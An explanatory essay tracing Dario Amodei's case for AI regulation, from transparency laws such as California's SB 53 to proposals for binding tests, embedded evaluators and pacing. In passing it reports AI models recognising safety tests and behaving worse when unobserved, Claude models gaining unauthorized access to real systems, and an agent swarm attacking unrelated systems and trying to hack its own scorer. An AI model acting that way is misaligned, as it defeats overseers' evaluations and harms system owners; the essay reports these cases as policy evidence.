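# Dario Amodei's case for targeted AI regulation that strengthens with evidence

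## What Amodei proposes and why

Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Claude models are among the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which cost so much to train that few companies attempt it. Since 2023 Amodei has warned that such models could cause disasters. They could help a person with little training make a biological weapon, make serious cyberattacks much easier, or escape human control, since developers cannot yet reliably predict how a model will behave. These are catastrophic risks, meaning risks of mass casualties or very large damage. Nobody knows how large they are or when they will arrive, and Amodei's proposal concerns what governments should do in the meantime.

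In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei urged governments to "intervene as surgically as possible", with rules that are simple, avoid collateral damage and impose the least burden necessary. He proposed starting with transparency laws, which make AI developers publish their safety practices and test results. Legislators should then add rules for specific risks as evidence of them emerges, and "if truly strong evidence of risks emerges, then rules should be proportionately strong". He thought much stronger action would require clearer evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed in January, and enough detail to write a rule that might work against it. He added that an honest search must also be able to find evidence of safety. Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he judged the evidence sufficient and called for binding tests of frontier models.

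Before he put transparency first, Amodei called for required safety testing. In July 2023 Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, as cars and airplanes do, and accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. Anthropic repeated the call for outside testing the following March in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). In November 2024 Amodei told a government-hosted summit that testing had to be mandatory, though flexible, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024). Miller (2024), in *Mandatory testing of AI systems needed soon, Anthropic CEO says*, reported that Amodei expected such testing to be needed within about a year. His transparency-first proposal narrowed this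 earlier request, and the June 2026 essay partly restored it.

Amodei gives two reasons for the narrowing. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 people could foresee the risks but not what form they would take or how to test for them. He also admits that the modest measures "have felt like all that was possible". A rule that legislators postpone for lack of knowledge becomes justified when they gain that knowledge, but one they postpone for lack of votes may have been justified all along.

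### The premises

Amodei's argument rests on five premises spread across his essays and letters, though he has never laid it out in numbered steps. Three are reasons to start small, one is a reason for the first rules to require disclosure, and one is a reason to have rules at all.

Amodei observes that regulation binds people who doubt the risk and may be right. He considers it an easy decision for a company to take voluntary precautions based on its own beliefs, but a law can destroy economic value and coerce "unwilling actors who are skeptical of these risks". He therefore thinks a credible danger is enough for Anthropic to spend its own money on precautions, but wants more evidence before the government imposes costs on others. This reasoning supports a higher standard of evidence for laws than for company policy, but doesn't establish how much higher. It also omits people outside the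 industry, who bear the risk of an unregulated model whether or not they agreed to it.

Amodei also argues for restraint because rules written before a risk has taken shape tend to target the wrong things. His evidence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy from September 2023 that tied stricter safeguards to defined levels of model capability. He said in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* that he spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on it for three months. Even so, he wrote in June 2026 that a fixed list of requirements is very likely to end up with minor items taking up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list.

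The 95 percent figure is illustrative, but others at the company describe the same problem in more detail. After the policy's first months, Anthropic found parts of it ambiguous and doubted that overly specific requirements would last. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the security standard drew effort toward a few prominent measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network. He worries that routine security work suffered. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard was supposed to stop Anthropic's own skilled employees from stealing a model.

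The treatment of cyberattacks in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is perhaps a better example than any Amodei gives of how hard it is to predict which AI dangers will matter first. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the research organization GovAI's blog, Williams and Freund noted that the February 2026 version dropped its references to cyber operations without explanation. They suggested that Anthropic may have come to think such risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Four months later, Amodei's main evidence for binding rules was the danger that frontier models pose to cybersecurity. If Williams and Freund guessed correctly, Anthropic misjudged the order of the dangers despite having far better access to the models than any legislature.

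Anthropic could at least correct its own policy quickly. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026, and no legislature revises statutes that often. Yet the RSP is also evidence for specific requirements. Karnofsky believes that without something very much like it, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant as they are to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting forbidden help from a model, in this case with chemical and biological weapons. The experience supports rules that regulators can change quickly more than it supports leaving out specifics.

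Amodei's third reason for starting small is that overreach provokes a political backlash that blocks later rules. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, after which the subject became polarized. He fears that badly aimed tests would amount to "safety theater" and make safety legislation look silly. Karnofsky has the same worry about company policies. Amodei supports the claim that overreach causes backlash mostly with his own impressions. He also says in his essay that US policymakers have largely rejected even "seemingly common-sense proposals" because trillions of dollars a year are at stake. If money rather than overreach drives the opposition, modest rules may win less goodwill than he hopes.

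The argument for disclosure is that it costs little and produces evidence. When one company reports that its model deceived testers, other companies can look for the same behavior, and outsiders can judge whether the problem is growing. The state laws that Anthropic backed exempt companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, so the expense falls on companies that can afford it. The rest of the sequence depends on disclosure producing evidence, because later rules are supposed to wait for that evidence.

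Publishing test results informs the public only as far as the tests are sound, and Anthropic's record gives some reason to doubt that they are. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of the RSP, described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Tests for loss of control have a different weakness. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of its safety tests as tests, and that when researchers altered a test model's internal state so that it no longer recognized it was being evaluated, it behaved worse.

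Amodei argues for regulation because competition makes voluntary action insufficient. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block outputs related to biological weapons, and on some models they account for close to 5 percent of the cost of serving users. Nothing obliges a rival to install or keep them. Amodei calls this a prisoner's dilemma because each company saves money by dropping the safeguard, but everyone is worse off if they all do. He put the point more bluntly in November 2024, saying "They just said they will" about the companies' published safety plans.

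Anthropic has since become an example of the problem. In its original RSP, it committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund found this reasoning largely sound, and concluded that it implies Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

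This last premise is a reason for having a law at all, but it also supports going beyond the first step, transparency. A company that is only required to publish its safeguards can still switch off its classifiers. The law makes that decision visible and relies on public disapproval to discourage it.

### The October 2024 post

Anthropic had conceded as much in October 2024. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* is the company's first full statement of the approach, and it names three elements of effective regulation:

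- **Transparency.** Companies would have to publish RSP-like policies, along with risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and there would be some way to check that the statements are accurate.
- **Incentives for better practice.** With transparency alone, Anthropic warned, "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". Regulators might list the threats that a company's policy has to address and leave the details to the company, or they might set the standard outright. Anthropic professed uncertainty about the mechanism and insisted only that it be flexible.
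- **Simplicity and focus.** Rules should be "as surgical as possible", because a link in people's minds between catastrophic risk and burdensome or illogical rules would be among the worst things that could happen to the cause.

The post's proposal was based on the RSP. Amodei had explained at the UK summit that the policy has an "if-then" structure, under which Anthropic will not deploy a model that shows certain dangerous capabilities, or train a more powerful one, until specified safeguards are in place. The policy's third safety level, for instance, applied once a model became operationally useful for catastrophic misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. It required security strong enough to keep criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model. A law with this structure would use quick tests to clear models that cannot do catastrophic harm and reserve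 the heavier duties for those that might. Amodei called RSPs a prototype for regulation and said they could not substitute for it. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and describe such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

Amodei's advice to legislators has an if-then form, like the RSP, but the RSP stated its conditions in advance. For legislation, he named no test result or type of incident that would trigger a particular rule. Someone therefore has to judge when the evidence is strong enough, and in June 2026 he made that judgment himself. Anthropic had taken a step toward defining such triggers in February, when it set a goal of publishing a "regulatory ladder" of policies that scale with risk. But stating thresholds in advance would not fully solve the problem, because Anthropic found its own thresholds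 far more ambiguous than it had expected.

### What "surgical" meant for SB 1047

Anthropic had already had to apply these ideas to a California bill, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety and security protocols much like the RSP, with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance on the protocols, and the state could have sued a company over an inadequate protocol before any harm occurred.

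Anthropic set out its objections in two letters. Amodei later called both his, though Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, signed the first. In that letter, dated July 23, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but offered support if legislators adopted all of its amendments. It objected mainly to enforcement before harm had occurred. The company argued that best practices in AI safety were still a matter of original research, and that there was a substantial risk the state would "simply be wrong about what is actually effective".

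Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each company would publish a protocol of its own design, and the state would intervene before any harm occurred only if the company failed to publish or follow it, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe occurred, with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, courts would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. A developer could share liability even when someone else had carried out the attack. Anthropic defended this by arguing that a laptop maker cannot prevent a terrorist from planning an attack on its machine, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse, and so has a duty to try. The scheme would also let skeptics ignore risks they did not believe in, at their own peril. It is weakest against very large harms, because the threat of a lawsuit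 deters a company only up to the value of what it has to lose.

In August, legislators amended SB 1047 to include some of the changes Anthropic had suggested. The comparison below draws on Amodei's second letter, Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, and the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
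|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished; some powers moved to the state's Government Operations Agency, which could set binding requirements for private auditors |
| Confine enforcement before harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent danger | The attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, but could still seek a court order to stop a violation |
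| Stop treating deletion of a model as a remedy | No explicit mention of deletion or full shutdown |
| Remove customer-identification duties for cloud providers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days, instead of 72 hours, to report safety incidents | Notice period still too short, in Anthropic's view |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Still too broad, in Anthropic's view |

Most of these requests fit the principle of cutting whatever does not bear on catastrophic risk. The last two are harder to reconcile with the rest of Amodei's case. Later rules are supposed to rest on evidence, some of which would come from incident reports and whistleblowers, yet Anthropic wanted slower reports and protections that covered fewer disclosures. It was concerned that a 72-hour deadline would distract people still handling an incident, and that loosely drafted protections could lead to leaks of trade secrets.

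Amodei signed the second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom, on August 21. Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and judged that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this. Amodei still worried that the audit rules were ambiguous and that the attorney general's power to seek court orders could lead to overreach. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. He wrote that prescriptive rules like those for aerospace and automobiles could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once best practices had settled. He called for binding tests 22 months after the letter.

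Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, which legislative staff described as "much narrower than its predecessor" in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). One reason Anthropic gave for endorsing SB 53 was that it relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

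## Transparency laws as the first step

While the California legislature was considering SB 53 in the spring of 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Amodei opposed the freeze in a June essay in the *New York Times*. He thought ten years was far too long for a technology that could change the world within two, and he objected that Congress would be blocking state laws without setting a national policy. He preferred a federal transparency standard, which could then replace the state laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the freeze.

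Six days later, Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which proposed such a standard for Congress or a state to adopt. The largest developers would publish a framework for managing risks, including at least chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and harms from misaligned autonomous models. They would certify that they follow it and, with each model release, publish a system card summarizing the model's tests and results. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower laws would protect employees who reported it. The minimum list of risks did not mention cyberattacks, which later became Amodei's main evidence for binding rules.

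Anthropic rejected rigid government standards because "evaluation methods become outdated within months". That is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to deny an agency the power to choose and replace tests. Frequent changes in tests also weaken the case for disclosure somewhat, because they make results hard to compare. Anthropic also wanted to stop companies from withdrawing their voluntary frameworks as their models became more powerful.

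### What SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) divides companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

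Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
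- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The cyberattack clause does not cover attacks in which a criminal closely directs the model. An earlier draft would have covered them because it included models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the July analysis *SB 53* (2025) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

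Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. With each new model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

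The law also covers models that a company uses internally but has not released, which may include its most capable model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, the period Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only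 if it happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under these definitions, if a foreign government stole a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The July draft would have required a report of the theft itself. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change as limiting certain categories of incident to those that result in harm. The change spares companies from reporting minor breaches, but it also removes much of the early warning that incident reports could provide.

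SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law.

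Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. They apply when a large developer fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a false statement, or fails to follow its own framework. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, and a single maximum penalty is now less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Bad publicity may deter these companies more than the fine.

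### How disclosure could become evidence

SB 53 includes a version of Amodei's plan to use disclosure to learn which risks deserve stronger rules. According to the law's findings, smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Whether legislators recognize that time will depend on the information they receive.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | What a legislator could learn |
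|---|---|---|
| Framework | The public | Which dangers each company tests for and what it promises to do about them |
| Risk summaries for a new model | The public, by the time of release | Whether models are approaching dangerous capabilities, by the company's own tests |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Possibly nothing, since the law provides no express route to the legislature |
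| Incident report | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Individual cases if officials forward them; otherwise anonymized, combined information once a year |
| Employee's report | Attorney general, a federal authority or the company | The same, for reports that reach the attorney general |

If several companies reported in their public documents that their new models had crossed their thresholds for help with biological weapons, legislators would have reason to write a rule about that risk, and could start from the better safeguards among those companies. But each company chooses its own tests and thresholds. The law's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but its operative sections require reporting without standardizing the risk assessments. Two companies could report different results because their models differ or because one of them ran easier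 tests, and readers may not be able to tell which from a short summary.

The July draft would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal use, disclose how much access outside assessors had received, and explain any decision to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also proposed annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law includes none of these requirements.

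### Do the laws spare small companies?

Some duties under SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act depend only on computing power, so Amodei was wrong to write in January 2026 that the laws "do not apply at all" to companies with under $500 million in annual revenue. Under SB 53, any frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. The RAISE Act imposes the first three duties on the same basis.

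The practical consequences are small. The basic report lists facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a company can include it in a document it already publishes. Both laws impose civil penalties only on large developers. California's whistleblower rules are the exception because an employee can enforce them in court against a frontier developer of any size.

Start-ups nevertheless dispute that revenue thresholds spare them, according to Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026), an essay for the legal publication *Lawfare*, he says he thinks legislators should pay less attention to what a bill exempts and more to what companies experience. He does not document particular costs, though some are easy to imagine. A growing company has to prepare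 before it crosses the threshold, and a start-up under common control with a larger company must count that company's revenue as its own.

Supporters reply that hardly any start-ups are near the thresholds. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer about an earlier draft with a $100 million revenue threshold, counted only two developers known to meet both conditions. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener listed start-up founders among those who welcomed the bill, though a sponsor's press release is weak evidence of what start-ups in general think. The statute's wording is better evidence because it defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, the required computing power. A start-up that adapts another company's model for its customers therefore appears to fall outside the law. Frazier's complaint is stronger against state AI laws in general than against this one.

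The revenue threshold may exempt too much. A company could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model while it had little revenue, and only California's basic duties would apply to it. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal suggested covering such companies by also counting research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois modeled laws on California's. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She did so despite an executive order from President Trump that Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes as an effort to limit state regulation of AI. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. Both laws use California's thresholds and its definition of catastrophic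 risk, but they shorten the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and raise the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million.

New York's main addition is a specialized regulator. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the law's final text, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and charges large developers for its costs. The office may share companies' summaries of internal risks with other parts of government, which SB 53 does not expressly allow, and its annual report can recommend changes to the law. New York's law therefore comes closer than SB 53 to having a mechanism for turning disclosures into new rules.

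Illinois added a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor sees unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the company, and must be paid the same whatever the result. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers lack auditing experience.

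### Companies write their own standards

All three laws hold a company to a framework that the company itself wrote, so a developer can still comply while promising little, a weakness Anthropic pointed out in October 2024. The Illinois audits don't change this, since they confirm companies' "compliance with their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a related case against copying California's law nationally. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the expert report Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient".

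Defenders of the approach can answer that nobody yet knows enough to write a better standard, as Anthropic argued against SB 1047. They can also say that published promises are now enforceable, so a company that quietly skips a promised safeguard breaks the law, which was not true in 2024. This is a real gain, but it also gives companies a reason to be vague, since precise commitments give the attorney general more to enforce than a promise to take appropriate measures. A company can also remove a commitment it finds inconvenient, as Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its voluntary RSP, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

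In an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project could make a legal claim only because SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a framework and follow it. But the claim depends on the meaning of a passage that OpenAI wrote and is free to clarify in its own favor.

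### The record in 2026

Of the three laws, only California's SB 53 is in force in 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois phases in its requirements over 2027 and 2028. SB 53 has required large developers to keep a framework on their websites since January 2026, and Anthropic published one written for the law in December 2025.

Much of the rest of the record is intentionally confidential. California exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' reports from its public records law. The state does not have to publish even combined information about incidents until January 1, 2027. New York's first annual report is due in 2028.

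Companies disclose some incidents voluntarily. Anthropic has reported three in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. SB 53 would have required a report only if someone was killed or injured, if the harm reached a catastrophic scale, or if a model had deceived Anthropic in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the public learns of such incidents only when a company chooses to disclose them, even though they bear directly on whether developers can control their models.

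When Amodei judged in June 2026 that the evidence justified binding tests, California's SB 53 had been in force for about five months, and the state's first summary of incidents was at least six months away.

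## How new evidence led to proposals for stronger rules

In January 2026 Amodei thought it might soon be time for targeted rules on biological weapons. Anthropic's test results that winter were still ambiguous. A rule requiring every frontier developer to run classifiers like Anthropic's would have suited that evidence, because the rule would have been narrow and Anthropic already knew roughly what the classifiers cost. Five months later Amodei proposed much broader rules, and his main evidence concerned a different danger.

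### Mythos Preview and binding tests

The cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, persuaded Amodei that transparency was no longer enough. In June he wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", and that frontier models could now disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might follow soon, and serious risks from autonomous AI perhaps not long after.

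Amodei modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If they pointed to unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. He also wanted protections against officials who might use the blocking power arbitrarily or to reward political friends.

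The evidence supports the cybersecurity part of this proposal well. If a model can help attackers break into banks, publishing a report on its abilities does not stop them. For the other three areas, Amodei had forecasts, although in January he had wanted evidence of a specific risk before legislators wrote a rule for it. The developer of a safe model would pay only for the test, which makes this mismatch less serious. He also notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, which makes it dangerous to wait for a demonstration. This is a good argument, but supporters of SB 1047 could have made it in 2024.

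The comparison with aircraft is less convincing because aviation regulators test for failures that engineers mostly understand, while some AI models recognize safety tests and behave better during them. Amodei's proposal sets no pass mark, so the testers or the government would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

He also expected stronger measures to be necessary if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes. He thought this could happen relatively soon, but did not say how anyone would recognize the change.

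### From testing to pacing

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for stronger rules. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task without being asked to. They also tried to hack the system that scored their performance.

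Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was just as misaligned with its developer's intentions but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

He responded with a three-step plan for pacing. First, each frontier company would enable embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access, to check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where such agreements are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.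 Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

The incident is good evidence for placing evaluators inside companies, where they could notice such behavior before a model is released. It is weaker evidence for slowing the whole industry, because OpenAI could also respond by confining and monitoring its agents better. Amodei's argument for slowing down also depends on the claim that models are gaining abilities faster than developers are learning to control them, and the acceleration of AI research is more relevant to that claim than the incident is.

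Measurements of that acceleration show large gains but leave its future speed uncertain. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days improved it by 23 percent. According to the post, the evidence is less clear on research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and the data do not show when AI research will be fully automatic.

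Amodei had also changed his mind about what a slowdown could achieve. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities.

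In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. His reason for taking further steps was that everything was now happening faster, with AI passing human abilities in one field after another. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
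2. Government agencies or organizations they license would test frontier models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement.
5. Legislation would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

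The extension to internal use fits the September evidence. The agents in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident were trying to manipulate their own evaluation, and a rule that applied only once a model was released to customers could easily come too late.

Amodei was most specific about the speed limit. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes his proposal for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The rule closely matches the evidence because it targets the process that worries him, in which each model speeds up work on the next. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company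 also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

A wait of that length would probably not gain the year or two Amodei hoped for. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive only about four months later, because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. Lifland estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which Lifland writes for, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. Even so, most of the slowdown Amodei hoped for would have to come from the agency's power to lengthen the wait or from the fifth principle.

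### Who decides that the evidence is sufficient

Amodei relied on his own judgment at each step, without triggers set in advance, so nobody can check whether he moved too early or too late by his own standard. He wrote in June that the risks were "clearly here", and in September that he had become convinced of the need to slow down. Legislators make the final decision, but they depend on AI companies for much of what they know.

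Skeptics who accept Amodei's account of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident can still point out that it did almost no harm, and people who wanted binding rules in 2024 can conclude from the same facts that he waited too long. A stated threshold for stronger rules would have narrowed that disagreement, though it might have proved as ambiguous as Anthropic's own thresholds. Legislators could instead appoint a body to review the evidence regularly and recommend rules, as New York's new office may do in its annual reports. Amodei's November proposal moves slightly in this direction by letting an agency set the length of the waiting period.

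It is also unclear whether the evidence came from transparency laws, as Amodei had planned. SB 53 may have required some of what Anthropic published about its own model, Mythos Preview, but the company was publishing test results before any law required it. For the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, Amodei cited an investigation by METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. On the acceleration of AI research, he cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's own publications. Companies may also have sent California confidential reports, but he did not rely on any.

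SB 53 might not have required a report of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. OpenAI might therefore have been free to keep quiet about an incident that helped change Amodei's mind. One could also take the disclosure as evidence that voluntary reporting works well enough without a law.

Amodei admits that voluntary reports have a related weakness. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but he says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Embedded evaluators would help if they could report their findings without the company's approval.

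### The leaked draft bill

On October 16, between the two pacing essays, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson said the bill represented the framework Anthropic had promoted since June and called the bill's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on."

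*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) show that the draft was weaker than the June proposal in several ways. The draft also fit poorly with Anthropic's position on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that in June the company had urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks.

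| | June proposal | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for blocking a model | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who decides | The government, in light of a third party's assessment | A federal court, on a petition from the Commerce Department | The government, through a defined administrative process |
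| Evaluators | A government agency, or private organizations it authorizes and inspects | Private evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves | Government agencies or organizations they license |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a rigorous federal law | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Federal law is mainly a minimum, and states can go further in most areas |

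The main AI safety bill already before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It too would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies and would override state laws on frontier AI. The discussion draft behind it limited the override to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

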